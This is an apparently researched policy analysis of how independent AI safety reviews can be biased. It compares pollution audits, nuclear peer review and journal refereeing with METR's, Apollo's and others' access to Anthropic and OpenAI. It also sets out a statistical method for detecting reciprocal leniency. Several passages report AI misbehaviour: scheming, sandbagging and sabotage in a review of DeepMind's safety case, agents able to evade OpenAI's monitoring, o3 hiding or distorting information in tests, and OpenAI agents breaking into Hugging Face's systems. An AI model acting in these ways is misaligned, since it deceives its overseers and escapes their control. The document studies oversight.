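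Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced back-checks at some factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution. They found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found that 59% did, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The old audits therefore caught at most about one in eight offending factories.

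In the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues think these factories expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and feared its penalties, which could include cutting off their electricity.

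Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When the researchers compared the same firms' work across the two systems, reports were still more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come from only honest firms joining it.

Gujarat's existing safeguards did not stop factories from hiring whichever auditor would give them a good report. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who cheated. An audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them all.

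The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

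Governments have adopted only parts of the package. Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest. India's 2025 national rules assign auditors to projects at random and bar them from auditing businesses in which they have a financial stake, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. Mongabay India notes that the rules don't address conflicts of interest caused by how auditors are paid.

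The Gujarat experiment did not directly test reciprocal review, because the factories never audited their auditors. It changed what an auditor could lose by upsetting a factory, which was mainly future fees. Two AI developers who test each other's models for free have no fees to lose, so paying them from a central fund would not reduce the risk of retaliation in a return review. Random assignment would reduce that risk only if it made a return review less likely.

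The comparison with Gujarat's pollution auditors is closer for third-party evaluators, whom developers usually choose and often pay. But pollution is much easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can measure the same chemical at the same pipe ten days later, while two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, dozens of audit firms and a regulator that punished violations. AI has only a few frontier developers and not many more qualified evaluators. Without a regulator that acts on the reports, more honest evaluations might not make developers more careful.

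### Nuclear operators and harsh peer review

The American nuclear industry is the best-known case of companies accepting severe criticism from their peers. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US nuclear power station belongs to it. The fullest account of its early years is Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the main reason INPO worked, which was that an accident at one plant would threaten every operator.

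Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, question them and look for bad habits as well as broken equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The engineers know their own plants will get similar visits, so there is some reciprocity. But INPO chooses the team and is responsible for the report, which makes it harder for two operators to trade favours.

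INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public. But the chief executives learn at a private meeting how the plants compare, and in Rees's account few of them wanted their colleagues to see them near the bottom. Secrecy also makes it easier for plant workers to admit mistakes. A campaign group sued to obtain INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

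A poor rating can also cost an operator money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Under federal law, operators must also contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant in the country exhausts its owner's insurance. An engineer who overlooks a danger at another company's plant may therefore leave their own employer paying part of the compensation.

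Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little improvement. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the chief executive soon left. The company was much more willing to listen to INPO once the regulator had closed the plant.

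Operators also had little to gain from each other's bad reviews. In INPO's first two decades, most American power companies sold electricity in their own territory and had few direct competitors. If a reviewer from Ohio criticised a plant in Georgia, no Georgia household could switch to the Ohio company. This reduced reviewers' temptation to exaggerate problems and made operators more willing to share embarrassing details.

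It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time, and there was no comparison group without INPO. INPO's reviewers also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years, and the NRC hadn't caught it either. Because INPO's ratings are secret, outsiders can't check how often its reviewers miss such problems.

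AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster will damage the others, but they have little else in common with those operators. They compete directly for customers, and no jointly owned insurer charges them more after a bad safety review. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model under the EU's AI Act, but no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. A voluntary review body without such an insurer or regulator behind it would have to rely mostly on embarrassment to influence developers.

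INPO's reviews also had a different purpose from those that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025. INPO criticized plant managers in private to make plants safer, while the NRC was responsible for assuring the public. AI developers could also keep their reviews private and perhaps find more flaws that way, but no American agency does the NRC's job for AI.

### Reviewers suggested by authors

Scientific journals allow a cleaner comparison between friendly and neutral reviewers. Many journals invite authors to suggest reviewers, and editors can send the same paper both to a suggested reviewer and to one they chose themselves. Any difference between the two reviews can't come from the quality of the paper.

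*Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication Between Peer Reviewers Suggested by Authors or by Editors* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) compared 788 reviews of 329 papers at ten biomedical journals. The two groups of reviewers wrote equally good reviews, judged by a standard scoring method, but the odds of recommending acceptance were about 1.6 times as high for reviewers suggested by authors. The gap was larger at the BMJ, where reviewers signed their reports, than at journals where reviewers were anonymous.

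Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006) found much the same in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* They studied 100 papers, each reviewed by one person the authors had suggested and one the editors had chosen. In the first round, 47 of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 10 recommended rejection, compared with 35 and 23 of the editors' choices. The gap had largely disappeared by the final round, after authors had revised their papers.

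Neither study shows which group was right. Authors may suggest friends, but they may also suggest the specialists who best understand their work, and an editor's choice may be too harsh on an unfamiliar method. The studies show that one review can look as thorough as another and still be more favourable. Someone who judged AI reviews by length, detail or technical quality could easily miss the difference.

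Letting authors suggest reviewers also made fraud possible. In 2015, the publisher BioMed Central retracted 43 papers after finding that people had faked reviewers, usually by supplying a fake email address for a real scientist. AI developers are unlikely to try this, because OpenAI and Anthropic are well known.

Journals also have an editor who can ignore a friendly review. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, editors sided with the suggested reviewer only about half the time when the two kinds of reviewer disagreed about a paper. When two AI developers agree to review each other, nobody chooses a second reviewer or decides between conflicting reports. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could do both, but the three companies would have to let it pick reviewers they might not want.

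## Independent evaluators inside AI companies: access, terms and findings

No frontier developer has publicly reviewed a rival's full safety case, but outside evaluators have done similar work. Some used only published documents, while others worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI and saw records that neither company would readily show the other. The developers still chose these evaluators and negotiated what they could see and publish.

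### Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend), even if it tried. According to the safety case, a model could do such harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, which means understanding what it is and what setting it is working in. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

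Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they had little contact with the company.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. It asks for enough confidence that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The review had five main steps:

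1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group did not settle on one view too early.
2. The team examined what the case claimed, which decision it supported and whether each part of the argument followed from the others.
3. They described the system for themselves and worked out ways it could cause severe harm, without relying on DeepMind's list of dangers.
4. They searched for counterexamples. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.
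5. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

The reviewers lacked basic information. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether the case covered Gemini alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. DeepMind said the case applied to internal deployment, but this could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

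DeepMind also did not explain what would make its safety case expire. Some of the skills behind stealth and situational awareness make a product more useful, so the company would be trying to improve abilities that the case assumed were weak.

The most serious new concern was about whether a model would need stealth to sabotage a company. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing this, and that a model under similar oversight would therefore need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples supporting this claim and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market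 within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, and the safety case was about deliberate harm. Still, a model might need to get only one bad change past its overseers to deliberately cause an outage like CrowdStrike's, and that may take much less stealth than a top human has.

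The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same view about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This gap matters in a case about scheming because a scheming model would have a reason to sandbag.

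One counter-case was that human oversight can fail because a model can produce more work than people can realistically check, and tired or hurried people tend to trust it. Another was that testing a model is not enough, and that evaluators should also examine the organisation that runs it, as aviation and nuclear regulators do.

These criticisms may be somewhat harsher than the case deserves. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a standard way to counter a developer's bias towards its own argument. They also judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for that or written it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and considered its gaps typical of the field.

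Safety engineers could find these problems without using the model, because most were in the definitions and the reasoning. However, they could not establish whether Gemini was able to scheme. A rival developer would probably have been better at that, but might have accepted the stealth assumption if it relied on the same one in its own work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much more access to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the company's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

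METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

Some of the evidence that persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so the company's published argument had not justified its confidence. A tally of passes and failures would still count the review as a pass, and a lenient reviewer could have reported the agreement and said little about the argument.

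METR also published two versions of the review, with an appendix explaining the differences. One reviewed the risk report as METR first received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Readers can therefore check whether METR softened its criticism after hearing from the company. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing their 2025 tests of each other's models, but readers can't make the same comparison for those tests.

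METR's next review of an Anthropic risk report covered the August edition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had read both the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought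 this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. The public version's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is accurate for 1.97 but would also fit 1.2. Anthropic had reason to be cautious because it suspected its estimate was too high. Even so, readers of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller speed-up, and only an evaluator with the private version could correct them.

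### Whether Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast

On 5 November 2026, METR also published the results of a longer investigation. It had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing power and unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it was quite uncertain and thought the rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Brinsa adds that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

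The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR therefore estimated that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one year.

METR's result depends partly on which models it includes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

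METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. It objected that people had put little effort into their answers, and that making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR warned that its own index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

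In September, Anthropic had said that it saw no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. This is consistent with METR's factor of two, which covers acceleration from every cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The table applies that 80% to the increase in speed above the earlier rate.

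| Overall speed compared with the earlier rate | Speed from AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.25 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times |

METR's central estimate therefore implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.8, below Anthropic's factor of two. AI alone would have doubled the pace only if the overall figure were at least 2.25, which is well within METR's range, so the evidence fits Anthropic's statement but doesn't confirm it.

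The dates also differ, because some of METR's data came from models that finished training after Anthropic's statement. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 that September. Anthropic also spoke of a "sustained" speed-up, so a recent burst would not have counted. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

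METR doesn't seem to have steered its work toward the answer it expected, since thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But the main finding wasn't clearly bad for Anthropic, because a company about to sell shares may be happy for investors to hear that its products are improving quickly. METR's criticism of the public risk report is better evidence that it was willing to embarrass Anthropic.

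The public can check very little of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. For example, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though with little confidence, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles.

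Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

This is a good argument for keeping the details from competitors, though the secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially. Another evaluator could examine the same evidence in confidence and report whether it agreed with METR.

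Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator with deeper access may learn more but be able to publish a smaller share of it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

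Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in its talks with evaluators, according to a person familiar with them. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

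OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, as described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' work devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring, including some that could have let agents avoid it.

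OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had redacted anything. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. It has three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

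OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with desks and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
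| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and, in general, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Apollo will publish two reports |
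| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can publicly object | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

Anthropic could redact so much of METR's November report because the report came from a separate project that began before this agreement. The new terms should leave METR freer to publish, but how much freer depends on what the narrow categories contain. Boero says Anthropic considers training details and computing power, among other things, to be trade secrets. A future report could need that very evidence.

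OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower or serve a different purpose:

- METR can sample records of the model's behaviour, and saved copies from different points, in the single large training run that it is assessing. The run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public. The two organisations intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.
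- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Critics argue that these agreements fall well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

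In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI and disclosed this in the article.)

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said the access includes source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. thezvi thinks the four agreements are worthwhile but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise.

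The choice of interviewees can matter as much as the choice of documents. Suppose that 10 of a hypothetical company's 200 relevant employees know about a problem. An assessor who interviewed 20 of the 200 at random would have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one person who knew. If the company chose the 20, it could leave out all 10 without anyone lying. Apollo's right to ask for other interviews helps, but Apollo has to know whom to ask for.

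Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but a true statement that only OpenAI could confirm may never become public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

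Employees may also be cautious with outsiders because, according to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. He says the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

All three researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

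Balesni's account is about access, so it doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a safety organisation, and people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. But even without knowing who was right, an engineer who has seen three colleagues dismissed after working with outsiders may become more careful and give an assessor shorter answers, especially if the confidentiality rules are unclear.

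A written promise not to punish staff for answering an assessor's questions would reduce this fear. It would work better if someone other than the employee's managers decided whether an answer had gone too far.

### Money, repeat work and former colleagues

Donations fund METR, which does not accept payment for its evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* states that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens for using their models. Much of METR's work would be difficult without this help, so a developer could still hurt METR by withdrawing access.

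Donors can have a financial stake in the companies being evaluated. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, also invested. There is no public evidence that either has tried to influence an evaluation. Dependence on donors could also bias evaluators toward finding risks. People who fund AI safety tend to be worried about AI, so an evaluator that kept finding little to worry about might struggle to raise more money. An evaluator with many donors who disagree with each other would be safer from both pressures.

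Developers also pay for evaluation work directly. In July 2024, Anthropic offered money to outside organisations that could build better tests of dangerous abilities, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. In thezvi's view, Goodfire's new role resembles contract work for OpenAI. Less is publicly known about whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Transluce.

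Repeat work could also make evaluators lenient, as it may have done with accounting firms that wanted to keep a client. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least seven reports that wholly or partly concerned Anthropic. METR doesn't seem to have lost work by criticizing the company so far. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and by October it had the deepest access of any of the company's evaluators. This may be because Anthropic needs METR's reputation, and a less famous evaluator might not be able to count on being invited back.

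Apollo has a different conflict of interest. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on a method for training models to scheme less, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). In tests the two organisations built, the model o3 hid or distorted relevant information in 13% of cases before this training and 0.4% after it. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's training gave newer models a reason to subvert their developer. If OpenAI still uses a version of the method, Apollo will be partly judging its own work, though few organisations know as much about how the method can fail.

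Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, and Balesni worked at Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Assessors with such histories may get franker answers from former colleagues, but they may also find it harder to publish findings that embarrass those colleagues. Apollo could limit this problem by listing each report's authors and their previous employers.

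### Who owns the evaluators

An evaluator can also lose its independence by being bought. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value more than money, but a company might try again to buy an assessor that turned it down, and that possibility would give the assessor's shareholders a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Goodfire is also tied to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which took part in one of its funding rounds in 2025.

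Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face. The month before, Nvidia had confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, releases its own models and has invested in OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. The $10 billion of Anthropic shares it agreed to buy in November is about 0.7% of Anthropic.

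A team at Hugging Face might formally satisfy Anthropic's rule against shareholding and financial dependence, but its parent company, Nvidia, would lose about $100 million for each 1% fall in Anthropic's share price. Whether Hugging Face would still count as a third-party evaluator depends on whether Nvidia's own models count as frontier models.

Chip sales could be a stronger source of bias than the shares. If customers left Anthropic for another developer because of a safety finding, that developer would probably buy more Nvidia chips, so Nvidia would lose little. Nvidia could lose a lot if governments or companies slowed down training everywhere in response to the finding. The Indian Express notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Anthropic's call for a slowdown. A Hugging Face team would therefore have more reason to be lenient about dangers that all frontier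 models share than about a fault that only Claude has.

Confidentiality would also be difficult. METR keeps its embedded team's work confidential from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. Hugging Face would similarly need to keep its evaluators' work confidential from an owner that invests in Anthropic's competitors.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so its staff have unusual knowledge of what such an attack looks like to the victim. Anthropic could use that experience without relying on Hugging Face for an overall verdict. For example, it could ask Hugging Face for a narrow test of its defences against similar attacks and have an evaluator without Nvidia's interests check the result.

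### Peers and third parties compared

Independent evaluators can have too little time to analyze everything themselves. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. A rival developer could send more people, but OpenAI would be less willing to let them in.

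| | Another developer | Third-party evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Staff build and test similar models every day, but may share the reviewed company's blind spots | Can bring different methods, such as safety engineering, but teams are small and may have little time |
| Access | Public APIs with some filters relaxed in the 2025 exercise; a competitor is unlikely to get internal records | Ranges from published documents to nearly what an employee can see, usually on terms the developer accepts |
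| Incentives | Fear of a harsh return review, competition for customers and concern for the industry's reputation | No return review, but may need future invitations, free use of models, donations or fees |
| Confidentiality | Anything the reviewer learns could help a competing product | Contracts and internal walls can protect secrets, though the evaluator may also work with rivals |
| Freedom to publish | Depends on the agreement; in 2025 each company published its own report after exchanging results | Ranges from needing the developer's approval to publishing without a veto, usually with redactions |

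## How to measure whether reviews are too favourable

If a rival developer scores a model's safety at 65 out of 100 and an outside evaluator scores it at 50, the rival may be lenient, the evaluator may be harsh, or both may be wrong. Psychologists face a similar problem when members of a group rate each other. They sometimes use the social relations model, which separates a rater's general habits from how that rater treats a particular person. This method suits developers that review each other, but there are too few frontier developers for it to settle much by itself.

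### Splitting a score into its parts

The model treats each score as a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + reviewer's severity + target's quality + pair effect + noise

A reviewer's severity is how far its scores tend to be above or below other reviewers' scores, so it is negative for a strict reviewer and positive for a generous one. A target's quality is how well its model does across all reviewers. The pair effect is what a reviewer adds or subtracts for that target in particular. Noise is luck, such as which prompts the testers tried.

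Reciprocity is the correlation, across all pairs of developers, between A's pair effect for B and B's pair effect for A. A value near 1 means developers get back the treatment they give, and a value near 0 means the two are unrelated. Fear of a harsh return review would push reciprocity above 0, but so would similar ideas about safety, since two developers who share them may sincerely think well of each other's models.

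In this invented example, five developers score each other's models out of 100, and a higher score means a safer model. The overall average is 60.

| Reviewer | A's model | B's model | C's model | D's model | E's model | Reviewer's severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65 | 70 | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| B | 61 | – | 60 | 58 | 58 | −2 |
| C | 47 | 49 | – | 58 | 56 | −6 |
| D | 58 | 52 | 67 | – | 67 | +1 |
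| E | 58 | 56 | 73 | 63 | – | +3 |
| Target's quality | −3 | −5 | +6 | 0 | +2 | |

A's scores average 64.75, which is 4.75 above the overall average. But A never reviews its own model, which is slightly worse than most, so the models it does review are slightly better than average. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* mentions formulas that correct for this. With five developers, a reviewer's severity (positive if it scores generously) is 16/15 of the average score it gives, plus 4/15 of the average score it receives, minus 4/3 of the overall average. For A, this is 69.07 + 14.93 − 80 = 4. Swapping the averages given and received gives the quality of A's model, −3.

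We can now look for favouritism. Given A's severity and the quality of B's model, we would expect A to give B 60 + 4 − 5 = 59. A gave 65, so the pair effect is +6. We would expect B to give A 60 − 2 − 3 = 55, and B gave 61, which is also +6. Neither score looks suspicious in the table, since A gave C's model an even higher score.

Multiplying the two pair effects within each of the ten pairs and adding the results gives 44. Half the sum of all 20 squared pair effects is 100. The reciprocity is the first number divided by the second, or 0.44. The pair A and B contributes 36 of the 44.

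These pair effects still contain noise, because each developer reviewed each model only once. Kenny notes that separating pair effects from noise requires more than one measurement, such as a second round of reviews. The noise in A's review of B is unrelated to the noise in B's review of A, so it makes reciprocity look weaker than it is. If half the variation in the measured pair effects is noise, a true reciprocity of 0.8 will be measured as about 0.4.

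### What five developers can't reveal

Five developers form at most ten pairs, which is too few for a firm estimate. Everything in the example is estimated from the same 20 scores, and a standard correction for this raises the reciprocity to 0.51. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 (assuming that pair effects follow a bell curve), so we can't tell whether the developers are trading favours. To confidently rule out zero, the corrected estimate would have to exceed about 0.7 with five developers, but only about 0.3 with ten developers and 45 pairs.

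Larger groups can leave some questions open too. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (Koster, Leckie and colleagues, 2019) analysed which colleagues 33 employees of a technology company asked for advice. Reciprocity within pairs was high, at 0.73. The correlation between asking many colleagues for advice and being asked by many was 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so it could plausibly be zero. The equivalent question for AI developers is whether a company that reviews everyone generously gets generous reviews from everyone.

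This method also misses part of the favouritism in small groups. If A and B each gave the other a 12-point bonus and nobody else had favourites, the calculation would show a pair effect of only 6. It would attribute the other half to A and B being more generous reviewers and having better models. With three developers, it would attribute the whole bonus to those causes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore couldn't use this method to detect mutual favours if they were the only companies in the scheme, however carefully they scored each other.

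Developers' scores of each other cannot show leniency that they all share, however large the group. If all five developers added ten points to every score, the overall average would rise to 70, but every severity, quality and pair effect would stay the same, as would the reciprocity. Outside evaluators could score the same models, which would show whether developers were more generous than outsiders. Their scores would not help estimate reciprocity, because outsiders have no models for anyone to review in return.

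### Five sources of a benchmark

An outside benchmark can come from other reviewers, from known defects or from later events.

| Design | What it can show | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers and outsiders review the same case | Whether peers are more favourable than outsiders on identical evidence | One group has better access or more skill, and nobody knows which group is right |
| Planted flaws | What share of known defects reviewers report | Reviewers spot the plants, or the plants are unlike real flaws |
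| Hidden repeat reviews | How much a verdict varies by chance | Reviewers recognise the case, and a reviewer who is always lenient looks reliable |
| Random assignment | Whether a relationship, such as an expected return review, changes the verdict | There are too few reviews, or companies refuse the reviewers they draw |
| Later incidents | Whether models that passed went on to cause harm | Incidents are rare and companies may not report them |

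Reviewing the same case twice takes a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on their review of Google DeepMind's safety case. At that rate, having both peers and outsiders review ten cases would take about 80 person-months. The two groups would also have to work separately until both had finished, because a peer who had seen the outsiders' list of problems would find it awkward to leave them out.

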